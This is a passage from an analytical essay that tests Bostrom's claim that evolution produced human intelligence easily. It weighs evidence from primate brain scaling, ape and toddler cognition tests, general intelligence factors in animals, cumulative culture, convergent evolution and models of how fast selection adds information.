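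The strongest evidence that humans are an outlier is relative brain size. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body mass and ancestry, and the excess remains under any reasonable choice of skulls or family tree. The claim has to specify relative brain size because it fails for absolute brain size. Rates of evolution support a narrower claim that relative brain size changed exceptionally fast on the human branch, though nearly as fast on a few others.

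The neuron counts and the volumes of the parts, however, suggest that the human brain is built much like other primate brains. Even if humans have the most cortical neurons, that alone would not make them an exception to the primate scaling rule. Bostrom's phrase about relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization is therefore half right. On present evidence, the large-scale organization changed little, but a threefold excess in size is not minor by primate standards. Brain measurements alone cannot show how much of an advantage in thinking that excess brings.

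## Comparing human thinking with that of other animals

A brain three times the expected size could bring a small advantage in thinking or an enormous one. Researchers have to compare what humans and other animals can do to find out which. The answer depends on which tasks they choose and on whether they test people individually or count what whole societies achieve.

### Why there is no simple scale

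Animals that are very good at one task are often poor at another that looks similar. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and a warbler can pick out a cuckoo's egg even when it differs only slightly from its own. But if the warbler misses the egg, it will feed the cuckoo chick, which looks nothing like a young warbler. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus says this is probably because warblers catch so many of the eggs that they seldom meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognizing one.

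Learning is not always the better strategy. Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus and recognize its flowers without learning. Bumblebees have to learn what a flower is and how to get food from each kind. This takes time and leads to mistakes, but it lets them live in many more places. Bumblebees would score higher on a test of flexible learning, although the cactus bee probably does better on its cactus.

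Biologists and psychologists have repeatedly proposed that some skill is unique to humans, then found it in other animals. Examples include tool use, signals that stand for things, memory of particular events, and causal reasoning. *What's so great about human intelligence?* (Gregg, 2022) describes an experiment in which a stick suddenly pokes out of a hole in a wall near some crows. The crows become very nervous unless they have first seen a person go behind the wall. In that case, they seem to infer that the hidden person is moving the stick.

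Dornhaus concludes that human thinking differs from that of other animals in degree. Bees can form simple concepts and honeybees communicate with symbols, but no other species matches humans in abstract thought, open-ended language, or how much they teach one another. A difference of degree can still make humans an outlier, but researchers need to give several species the same tests to show that it does.

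### Apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from starting school. Each ape and child did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places, choosing the larger of two quantities, or using a stick to reach food. The other six were social, such as copying a person's solution to a problem or following their gaze.

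The researchers wanted to decide between two explanations of human ability. If humans simply have more general intelligence, with better memory and faster learning, the children should have outperformed the apes by a similar margin in every area. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which the researchers favoured, young children are ahead mainly in the social skills that let them learn from others, and they later use those skills to acquire most other human abilities.

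| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (grasping what others see or intend) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

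The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. But both results depend on how one combines the tasks. Each overall score is the average of three scales, so the social learning scale counts for a third of the social score, though it had only three trials. That scale accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in social scores between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children would still lead, but by 20 percentage points instead of 38.

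The tie on causality is even more fragile because it depends on one task, using a stick to reach a reward, which each subject tried only once. Chimpanzees did far better than children on that task (74% against 23%). Children did better on the other three causal tasks, and without the stick task they would lead on causality by about 80% to 63%.

Guessing also hides differences. Suppose a child or ape knows the answer on a share *k* of the trials and guesses between two cups on the rest. Its score *p* will then be

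*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*p* − 1

In one causal task, subjects could find hidden food from the noise it made. Children scored 85% and chimpanzees 61%. If the task used two cups, as a later version for birds did, guessing alone would score 50%, and these results would mean that children knew the answer 70% of the time and chimpanzees 22%. Subjects could score by guessing on nine-tenths of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, so the raw scores understate physical differences more than social ones.

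Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the causal tasks allow another explanation. Humans may be better at reasoning about hidden causes in general, and other people's thoughts may be one kind of hidden cause. The human advantage would then be broader than the overall scores suggest, but still not a uniform advantage in memory and learning.

A more basic criticism is that the apes and the children differed in much more than species. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) points out that the researchers tested the apes in cages and compared toddlers with apes aged 3 to 21. The children came from families that had answered advertisements, and had spent their lives among people who point at things and look at what they are talking about. Several of the social tasks depended on this kind of experience, and the apes had much less of it.

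Other experiments suggest that such differences matter. In one earlier study, 48 children were better on average than eight apes at using a person's pointing to find a hidden object. But two of those apes, which people had raised in a human cultural environment, did about as well as the children. In another study, one-year-olds often pointed at an out-of-reach toy less than two metres away, while apes always walked as close as they could to food six metres away before gesturing. When Leavens and his colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at a distance closer to that of the toys, about half signalled from where they were, much as the children had.

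Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their apes lived in sanctuaries in close contact with people, and the children were shyer than the apes during testing. An ape's boldness was unrelated to its scores on the social tasks. The cages alone can't explain the results, since the chimpanzees were also in cages for the physical tasks and matched the children on those. Upbringing is a better alternative explanation, because it would affect the social tasks most. Young children probably have a large advantage in learning from people, but this experiment can't show how much of it is inborn.

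The children's age is at least as important for Bostrom's argument. Equal scores on the physical tests at two and a half don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world. Children go on to improve greatly, and researchers who gave similar tests to children, chimpanzees and bonobos of different ages found that the children developed faster. Culture must account for some of that improvement, but it would be unethical to raise a child without culture to find out how much.

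Other species score surprisingly close to one another on the same tests. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tests for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks. The researchers tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, although one dropped out during the second round. Compared with the apes Herrmann's team had tested, the ravens did about as well with quantities and theory of mind, slightly worse with causes and communication, and clearly worse with space. Their scores hardly changed over the four rounds.

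Eight birds are a small sample, and the people who tested them had also raised them, which may have helped the birds on the social tasks. Pika and colleagues report that the gap between ravens and apes varied significantly from one kind of task to another, but the *P* value was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Baboons and long-tailed macaques, which another team tested in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, also scored much like the great apes. Either ravens, monkeys and apes have similar abilities, or the tasks are too coarse to show the differences between them, in which case they could also miss differences between apes and humans.

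### General intelligence in animals

Some psychologists avoid choosing between tasks by asking whether one ability underlies performance on all of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman explained this with a general factor that he called *g*. In its simplest form, the model is

*x<sub>ij</sub>* = *m<sub>j</sub>* + *l<sub>j</sub>g<sub>i</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*

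Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the score of individual *i* on test *j*, and *m<sub>j</sub>* is the average score on that test. The individual's general ability is *g<sub>i</sub>*, and *l<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly the test depends on it. The term *e<sub>ij</sub>* covers everything else that affects the score, such as a special talent or a bad day.

Animals show a similar pattern. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a *g* factor in monkeys and apes, mice, dogs and some birds, and says that it typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in performance. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* says that it accounted for 38–43% in mice across five learning tasks. Song sparrows are an exception. Researchers needed two factors to describe their scores, possibly because individual birds' results were inconsistent from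 year to year.

A share of 40% requires only weak links between the tests. If there are *n* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first factor, in the simplest method of calculating it, accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

With five tests, a share of 40% means that *r* is only 0.25. Completely unrelated tests would still give a share of 20%. There is also evidence against a single ability. *A Modular Mind?*, which examines seven primate species, notes that brain damage can impair one human ability and spare others, as one would expect if the mind were mostly made up of specialized parts that evolved separately.

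A *g* factor also can't show whether humans are an outlier, because it describes how individuals differ within one population. If every mouse scored ten points higher on every test, the averages *m<sub>j</sub>* would rise, but the correlations and the share of variation that *g* accounts for would stay the same. *g* can therefore account for about 40% of the variation in both mice and humans even though their abilities are far apart. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* adds that the standard statistical methods estimate ability relative to the population tested, so the estimates are not properly comparable with those for another population, even on the same tests. The mechanisms may differ too. Animals may do well across tasks because they are good at forming associations, while humans more often look for rules.

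Researchers can compare species directly by treating each species as if it were an individual, as Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) did in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*. According to Woodley of Menie (2022), they counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 primate species, using more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, which suggests a general factor that differs between species.

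This kind of index depends on what observers notice and publish. The later study *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* instead recorded only whether a species showed each behaviour. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of recorded cases of tool use in non-human primates. Their rates are two to five standard deviations above the average, even after correcting for how much attention each group receives. So humans are not the only primates far outside the usual range for tool use. But the method can't measure how much further out humans are, since scientists don't publish reports of everyday human tool use.

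The research on *g* weakens the idea that general problem-solving began with humans. If mice, dogs and monkeys all have abilities that work across many tasks, evolution had general abilities to improve long before the human lineage existed.

### Cumulative culture and the lone human

No individual, however clever, could work out modern medicine or metalworking from nothing. Humans have both because of cumulative culture, in which each generation learns knowledge and techniques from the last and adds to them. Tomasello (2018), who worked with Herrmann on the ape and child tests, argues that this process accounts for the complex technologies, symbol systems and institutions of human groups. Language makes cumulative culture far more powerful, since people can learn from others' successes and mistakes without having seen them.

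A simple model shows how a modest difference between individuals could become an enormous one between societies. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the techniques it inherits and invents *d* new ones. If *K<sub>t</sub>* is the number of techniques in generation *t*, then

*K<sub>t+1</sub>* = *fK<sub>t</sub>* + *d*

The number stops growing when losses equal inventions, at *K* = *d*/(1 − *f*). A species that keeps half of what it inherits ends up with twice as many techniques as one generation can invent. If it keeps 90%, it ends up with ten times as many, and if it keeps 99%, a hundred times. Doubling inventiveness only doubles the total. The model leaves out that inventions build on one another and that larger populations produce more of them, but it shows why reliable learning can matter more than individual cleverness.

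The widest gap in the ape and child experiment was also in reliable learning. Apes have traditions that differ between groups, but *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* finds little evidence that they teach explicitly. A young ape usually watches an adult at close range, and the adult merely tolerates it.

The evidence for this contrast may be biased against apes. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* reports the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that scientists assume differences between human groups are cultural, but demand proof that apes acquired theirs by imitation or teaching. A fairer standard might well show that apes have more culture than sceptics allow, but it would not close the gap in accumulated knowledge. Even most researchers who study wild apes accept that humans have by far the most culture of any primate.

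The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence objects that Bostrom treats human intelligence as a characteristic of individuals. He thinks people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another to plan together. As individuals became more intelligent, their societies became more complex, so he finds it hard to separate individual intelligence from that of the society. If he is right, comparing one human with one chimpanzee leaves out much of what makes humans powerful.

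Lawrence's objection is only partly fair to Bostrom, who counts culture among the human advantages. It is stronger against the claim that humans are the "stupidest possible" species able to start a technological civilization, because this ranks species by the intelligence of their members. If civilization depends mainly on how well a species learns from its own past, two species with equally intelligent members could differ greatly in their chances of starting one.

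However, a society can sustain culture only if its members can learn it, remember it and pass it on. Apes that grow up among people can learn to follow pointing as well as a toddler does, but none has learned a full human language. So individual humans and apes must differ in some way, even if the difference is in learning from others rather than in solving puzzles alone. In the simple model, *f* is partly a property of individual minds.

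Culture can also make individuals better at solving problems alone. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, testing both in zoos so that their living conditions would be similar. The Sumatran orangutans were more cautious and better at solving problems and holding back impulses. Forss and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that animals with more chances to learn from others gain more from remembering well and learning quickly, and so evolve to do both better. Two species provide only one comparison, and they differ in other ways too, but the result fits Lawrence's view that individual and collective intelligence grew together.

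*The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes how this could become a feedback loop. When animals can learn useful knowledge from others, selection favours larger brains and longer childhoods for learning it. Better learners can then sustain more knowledge, which strengthens the selection. Such a loop could produce a species whose individuals are much more intelligent than those of related species, even if culture first made intelligence worth having.

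Because of cumulative culture, how far humans are an outlier in thinking depends on whether one compares societies or individuals. Human societies know and can do far more than any other animals. It is much less certain how far a lone human without culture would exceed an ape, and tests of toddlers suggest that the difference would be small in some areas. Bostrom's claim about the minimum level still holds if it is restated as a claim about the ability to sustain cumulative culture, but it is then less informative about raw problem-solving, because humans could be near the minimum for culture and well above the minimum for working things out alone.

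Culture also affects his argument about timing, which requires civilization to follow quickly once a species is intelligent enough, because knowledge takes time to build up. Dornhaus dates the first clear signs of fully human innovation, including varied tools and jewellery, to about 50,000 years ago, though estimates go back as far as 250,000. The human braincase had by then been expanding for about two million years. A delay of 50,000 years is 2.5% of that period, so brains probably had little time to improve while knowledge accumulated. A delay of 250,000 years would have given them five times as long.

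### Clever animals in separate lineages

To judge how easily intelligence evolves, we need to know how many times it has evolved independently. Apes provide little evidence about this. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* explains that they are clever partly because they share recent ancestors with humans, and that an intelligent species will usually have intelligent relatives whether or not intelligence is easy to evolve. Neanderthals don't count as a separate case for the same reason. Better evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which similar traits arise independently in lineages that separated long ago.

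Octopuses are the example most distantly related to humans. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of the two to at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, and it was also an ancestor of earthworms. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools, communicate visually and have good memories.

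The ancestors of humans and crows separated about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube, without being trained to. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves and pass on ways of using them. They also deceive one another to protect their food stores. Birds do all this without the layered cortex that mammals have, though Pika and colleagues cite recent evidence that part of the bird forebrain has a similar organization.

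Elephants are closer relatives, and our last common ancestor with them lived about 100 million years ago. They use tools, have some sense of number, and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognize its own reflection. One review judged them comparable to the great apes.

Several lineages, including those of octopuses and crows, evolved flexible learning or tool use separately. This makes it much less likely that these abilities required an extraordinary accident that Earth was lucky to have had once. Evidence against each such obstacle is also some evidence against the view that intelligence as a whole was hard to evolve.

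*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* tries to extend the argument by combining two cases. Octopuses show that evolution can get from a very simple nervous system to octopus-level intelligence. The common ancestor of humans and dolphins was a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs and was probably less intelligent than a modern octopus. Dolphins therefore show that evolution can get from below octopus level to dolphin level. Together, the two cases seem to cover the whole range from worm-level to dolphin-level intelligence.

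This works only if intelligence can be put on something like a single scale, as the essay says. An octopus and an early mammal might have solved equally hard problems with quite different brains, and one design might have been much easier to improve than the other. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether an animal's intelligence is scalable, and they draw a comparison with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that don't easily transfer to other tasks. If the octopus's kind of intelligence can't grow much further, the ease with which it evolved is weak evidence of how hard it is to reach the human kind.

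The separate lineages may also have inherited the same lucky feature. Eyes evolved in many lineages and look very different in flies, octopuses and people, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. The same could be true of brains. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor might have had some rare feature that made all later intelligence possible. We can't tell from convergence after that point how improbable the feature was.

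Only the human lineage has taken the last step, from the intelligence of a crow or an elephant to that of humans, so the examples of convergence don't show how likely that step is. It may be the step that depends most on culture, and clever animals often lack something that cumulative culture needs. Readers who discussed *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* pointed out that octopuses die after breeding, so they cannot pass on what they know to their young, and that dolphins are sociable but have no limbs for making complex tools. These objections apply less to crows and elephants, which live in social groups and can handle objects.

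### Is human-like intelligence repeatable?

Biologists have long disagreed about what this record shows. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in his 2003 book *Life's Solution* that evolution on other planets would produce solutions similar to those on Earth, and that creatures functionally similar to humans are inevitable. Supporters of this view can cite traits such as the eye, which evolved many times because it is useful and there are a limited number of good ways to build one.

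Conway Morris later emphasized the gap between humans and other animals. In a talk reported in Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*, he maintained that animals would never match human introspection and abstraction, or understand jokes, irony or complex numbers. The two views are compatible, since human-like minds might be inevitable somewhere even if no living crow or ape is on the way to having one. But a wider gap makes today's clever animals weaker evidence that something will cross it.

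George Gaylord Simpson argued in the 1960s that human evolution depended on a long sequence of particular events that would be very unlikely to recur on other planets. Ernst Mayr stressed that of the billions of species that have lived on Earth, only one built a civilization. More recently, the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver used long-isolated continents as natural experiments, noting that human-like species had tens of millions of years to evolve independently in Australia and South America, but none did. He also warned against assuming that evolution tends toward intelligence because intelligence is our speciality, since elephants could use the same reasoning to conclude that animals tend to evolve long noses.

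Dornhaus takes a position between these two. She expects problem-solving, learning and navigation to be common wherever complex life exists, because they have evolved repeatedly on Earth and provide a net benefit in many conditions. She thinks human-like intelligence is probably rare. If each living species counts as one opportunity, it has arisen in about one in ten million. It was absent for roughly 99.9987% of Earth's history, while communication and navigation are far older.

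The figure of one in ten million is a weak basis for estimating how likely human-level intelligence is to evolve, as Dornhaus partly acknowledges. If the first species to become this intelligent prevents any other from doing so, Earth's history counts as a single trial with a success rate of 100%. Species are also not independent trials, since thousands of beetle species share most of the traits that make them unlikely to become this intelligent. The late appearance of human intelligence is not strong evidence that it was improbable, because large animals with complex brains had to evolve first.

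Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first technological species could prevent a second, and a simple calculation shows how easily this could happen. If five isolated lineages each had the same constant chance per year of producing a human-like species, with an average wait of 100 million years, the first success would come, on average, 25 million years before the second. Humans spread across the world within perhaps 50,000 years of becoming fully inventive, so they would almost certainly have reached everywhere long before a rival evolved.

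This weakens Lineweaver's evidence from the continents but does not eliminate it, because if the average wait for a human-like species were very short, several continents should have produced one long ago. Pre-emption explains why there is no second civilization now, but not, by itself, why no dinosaur or early mammal built the first. That absence is hard to interpret, since humans might never have evolved if one had.

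Even if human-like intelligence is rare, it might not be hard to build. It may require an improbable series of mutations, or the mutations may be common enough but seldom bring a net benefit. Gregg favours something like the second explanation. He notes that most animals do well without language or a deep understanding of causes, and he doubts that a species of highly intelligent crows would be better off. Dornhaus points out that many large mammals live on the African savannah without anything close to human intelligence, and that early humans did not become more numerous as their brains grew. Edge's *Human Evolutionary Exceptionalism* adds that ordinary natural selection can explain exceptional traits, and could have produced even language gene by gene. If intelligence is rare mainly because it seldom brings a net benefit, engineers can avoid the problem by rewarding it directly, but this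 will not be enough if the necessary changes almost never occur.

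## Estimating how much selection acted on intelligence

If greater intelligence seldom brings a net benefit, natural selection should seldom have favoured it. Bostrom's phrase "a small portion" is consistent with this, but estimating the portion requires choosing what to count. Organisms and neurons are the easiest to count, and counting them makes the portion look minuscule. Estimates of how much information selection can add to a genome come closer to measuring selection, but they differ by a factor of thousands.

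### Counting organisms and neurons

Shulman and Bostrom compare the roughly 5×10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar cells alive today with a human population of fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> before farming. If every organism counts once, people made up at most about two in every 10<sup>24</sup> organisms.

But a headcount does not measure selection, which needs inherited differences that affect reproduction. A trillion genetically identical bacteria undergo no selection, however many of them die, while a few hundred varied finches in a drought may undergo a great deal. Even in a varied population, the effect of selection does not grow in proportion to the number of individuals. In a simple model, a new variant that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s* spreads from one copy through a population of *N* in about this many generations:

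*t* = (2 ln *N*)/*s*

A mutation with a 1% fitness advantage takes about 1,800 generations to spread through a population of 10<sup>4</sup> individuals and about 14,000 to spread through one of 10<sup>30</sup>.

A larger population does have more mutations. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, compares a hundredfold increase in population to buying a hundred times as many lottery tickets. Population size is therefore a rough guide to how many mutations have occurred, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the evolutionary search, but it does not show which traits selection favoured.

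Counting neurons at least leaves out organisms without a nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the world's 10<sup>19</sup> insects have 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, for a total of 10<sup>24</sup>. They multiply this by ten, to 10<sup>25</sup>, to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small crustaceans). The people alive before farming had fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons between them (10<sup>7</sup> people × 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each), less than one ten-millionth of the total.

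The insect figure is deliberately high because Shulman and Bostrom wanted a cautious estimate of the computing needed to simulate all these neurons. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If the average were 5,000, there would be about 50,000 insect neurons for each human neuron, rather than a million.

Even with a better average, the ratio would measure the wrong thing. It gives the human share of the world's nervous tissue, but selection for intelligence also acted on crows, octopuses and bees, and much of the selection on people had nothing to do with thinking. Both counts also compare humans with all other life at a single moment. Bostrom's argument depends more on how much selection acted on intelligence across all the generations that led to humans.

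### How many bits selection can add

Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit rules out half of the possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Going from 16 to 8, then 4, then 2 takes three halvings, so this is three bits of selection.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit that he first derived in 1995. He measures information in the traits of a population, not in its DNA. If half the members of one species have blue eyes and half brown, while all the members of another have blue eyes, the second species has one more bit. Halving the spread of body weights around their average also adds one bit. If each pair has *N* offspring, the most that a species can gain over the long run is about

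log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation

With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit. All the traits under selection share this limit, including those of the immune system and the rest of the body.

In the family tree that Miller and colleagues used, humans and chimpanzees split 7.43 million years ago, or roughly 250,000 to 300,000 generations at 25 to 30 years each. At one bit per generation, selection would have added at most 300,000 bits in total on the human side, which is less than 40 kilobytes. The human genome, with 3 billion positions and four possible letters at each, has room for 6 billion bits.

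Worden supposes, as an illustration, a rate of a tenth of a bit per generation for the brain alone. Over the 100 million generations since animals first had complex brains, this gives 10 million bits. The same rate since the split from chimpanzees gives 25,000 to 30,000 bits, or about 0.3% of the total. Worden concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the enlarged brain mostly contains more of the same kinds of circuits. This agrees with the neuron counts, which show that the human brain is built much like those of other primates.

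The percentage is uncertain because it divides one upper limit by another. If earlier animals gained information much more slowly than the limit allows, while human ancestors came close to it, the human share would be larger. The tenth of a bit is also an assumption, so the calculation does not measure how much selection acted on the brain. Even a few bits can have a large effect. For example, a mutation that gives neuron-producing cells one more round of division could double the number of neurons.

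In 1999, the physicist David MacKay found a far higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. As Worden describes the model, a genome is a row of *G* bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies. If the bits start at random, fitness has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The surviving half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so mean fitness rises by about 0.4√*G*. Sex sustains these gains by shuffling the survivors' bits into new combinations. Without it, the population gains only about one bit per generation.

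For a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> bits, √*G* is 10,000. At about 10,000 bits per generation, a population would have no bad bits left after several thousand generations, so MacKay's limit would hardly constrain human evolution.

Worden replies that a product would be a more realistic model of fitness than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails. He imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and evolves in ten four-bit stages, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At each stage, one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and this type takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation.

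This example assumes that the stages happen one after another. When genetic changes are useful independently, sex lets them spread at the same time, which is the advantage in MacKay's model. Worden's objection is strong for a new organ whose parts are useless alone, but weaker for adjustments to a working organ, where many small genetic effects roughly add up.

A summary of the dispute on the forum LessWrong concludes that Worden's figure must be wrong or depend on additional assumptions. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, identify one such assumption: the early limits left out chance. They define information as the difference between the outcomes that are likely with selection and those that are likely without it. The gain per generation, they prove, cannot exceed

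*k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size (not the number of offspring, as in Worden's formula), and *C* measures, in bits, how much individuals differ in fitness. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. Selection strong enough to spread a variant from one individual to everybody in a single generation gains only one bit per unit of *C*. Weak selection can gain up to *N* bits per unit, because gene frequencies already drift by chance and selection only has to bias that drift.

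| Limit | Bits per generation | Total since the split from chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, with four offspring per pair | 1 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues, with *N* = 10,000, *C* = 0.03 and *k* = 2 | 600 | 150 to 180 million |
| MacKay, with *G* = 10<sup>8</sup> | about 10,000 | No practical limit, since the model would run out of bits to improve |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because each theory defines information differently. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that 600 bits per generation ever accumulated for long, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions would have reversed earlier gains. The true total could lie almost anywhere below these limits, and none of the theories indicates how much of it went to intelligence.

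Mutations keep damaging genes, so selection is also needed to maintain existing traits. In simulations by Hledík and colleagues, selection kept removing harmful mutations after the population had stopped improving. If people with a mutation that impairs learning leave fewer children, that is selection for intelligence even if the average never rises. There may therefore have been much more selection for intelligence than the increase in intelligence suggests.

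### Competing demands and costs

Whatever the total amount of selection was, intelligence had to compete for it with traits such as metabolism and immunity. Parasites keep evolving ways around immune defences, so their hosts need continual selection just to stay as healthy as before. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

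The costs of a better brain can also turn selection against intelligence. Suppose a mutation improves learning, so that animals that live another ten years have 10% more offspring. Suppose also that the extra food and slower growth cost every carrier 4% of its offspring. If *p* is the chance of surviving each year, the net effect on fitness is

10% × *p*<sup>10</sup> − 4%

If 95% of animals survive each year, 60% survive the ten years, and the mutation raises fitness by 2%. If only 80% survive each year, 11% survive the ten years, and the mutation lowers fitness by about 3%. A lineage that moves between safe and dangerous places could therefore go through long periods of selection for intelligence followed by long periods of selection against it. These might cancel out, and it is unclear whether the portion should then count as large or zero.

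### Why selection may not divide into shares

A deeper problem is that selection acts on whole organisms. When a hawk catches a mouse, the mouse may have been slow, ill, easy to see against the soil and late to notice the hawk. Its death removes the genes behind all these traits together, so no fact about the death determines what share of it was selection for intelligence.

Biologists can still separate direct selection from correlated responses, with an equation that Russell Lande introduced:

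Δ*z* = *Gβ*

Δ*z* lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. *β* lists the direct selection on each trait, meaning how strongly it affects fitness when the other traits stay the same. *G* is a table of how much each trait varies genetically and how far the same genes affect pairs of traits. (It has nothing to do with MacKay's *G*.) For two traits, the equation becomes

Δ*z*<sub>1</sub> = *G*<sub>11</sub>*β*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>12</sub>*β*<sub>2</sub>

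Δ*z*<sub>2</sub> = *G*<sub>12</sub>*β*<sub>1</sub> + *G*<sub>22</sub>*β*<sub>2</sub>

Let the first trait be resistance to disease and the second intelligence, and suppose that some genes improve both. If each trait has a genetic variance of 1 and their covariance *G*<sub>12</sub> is 0.6, different patterns of selection have these effects:

| Direct selection on resistance | Direct selection on intelligence | Change in resistance | Change in intelligence |
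|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.082 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.130 | 0.11 |

In the first row, intelligence rises although it has no effect on fitness. In the second, it rises although selection acts directly against it, and in the third, it stays the same although that selection is stronger. A record of how intelligence changed would therefore not be enough to determine how much selection acted directly on it, or even in which direction.

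Nor does it help to know everything in the equation. The rate at which selection raises fitness is

*β*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>*G*<sub>11</sub> + 2*β*<sub>1</sub>*β*<sub>2</sub>*G*<sub>12</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>*G*<sub>22</sub>

For the last row of the table, this comes to 0.0100 + 0.0060 + 0.0025, or 0.0185. Resistance alone accounts for 54% of the total and intelligence alone for 14%. The remaining 32% comes from genes the two traits share, and there is no biological rule for dividing it between them, so intelligence's share could be anything from 14% to 46%. If the traits shared no genes, the middle term would be zero and the shares would be definite, but an animal has thousands of traits, and many of them share genes.

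The result also depends on which traits a biologist includes. González-Forero (2024), *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used a mathematical model of human ancestors and found that brains could expand to human size with no direct selection on brain size. Direct selection acted on the number of ovarian follicles, which determines fertility in the model, and brain size rose with it. Yet the females in this model get their energy by using skills that their brains support. They leave more offspring partly because they solve problems better, which is selection for intelligence in the ordinary sense, although none of it appears in the equation as direct selection on brain size. An earlier study that González-Forero cites reached the opposite conclusion about brain size, but it assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter.

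### What remains of Bostrom's claim

The objection applies to traits within one population, not to separate populations. None of the selection on bacteria and plants was for intelligence, so Bostrom's claim is true of all life on Earth almost by definition. That doesn't settle how much selection acted on intelligence in the lineage that led to humans.

For that lineage, one can ask about strength instead of shares, that is, how much differences in intelligence affected the number of offspring with other traits held constant. This quantity, *β*, is well defined once someone has specified the traits. It may often have been small or negative because of the drawbacks of a better brain. The objection does not apply to this question, but answering it requires evidence from actual populations.

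Another version of the argument, also stated without shares, is that an engineering search that rewards only problem-solving should raise intelligence faster than natural selection did. This is plausible, but correlated responses make the gain hard to predict. In the last row of the table, intelligence rises by 0.11 per generation, and 0.06 of that comes from selection on disease resistance. Suppose an engineer applied the same overall amount of selection, 0.0185, to intelligence alone. Direct selection on intelligence would be √0.0185, or 0.136, and intelligence would rise by that much per generation. That is only 24% faster, not the sevenfold improvement that intelligence's 14% share of selection might suggest. The advantage would be much greater in the third row, where intelligence does not rise under natural selection. So even if we knew the exact share, we could not tell from it how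 much effort engineers could save.

### Selection on genes active in the brain

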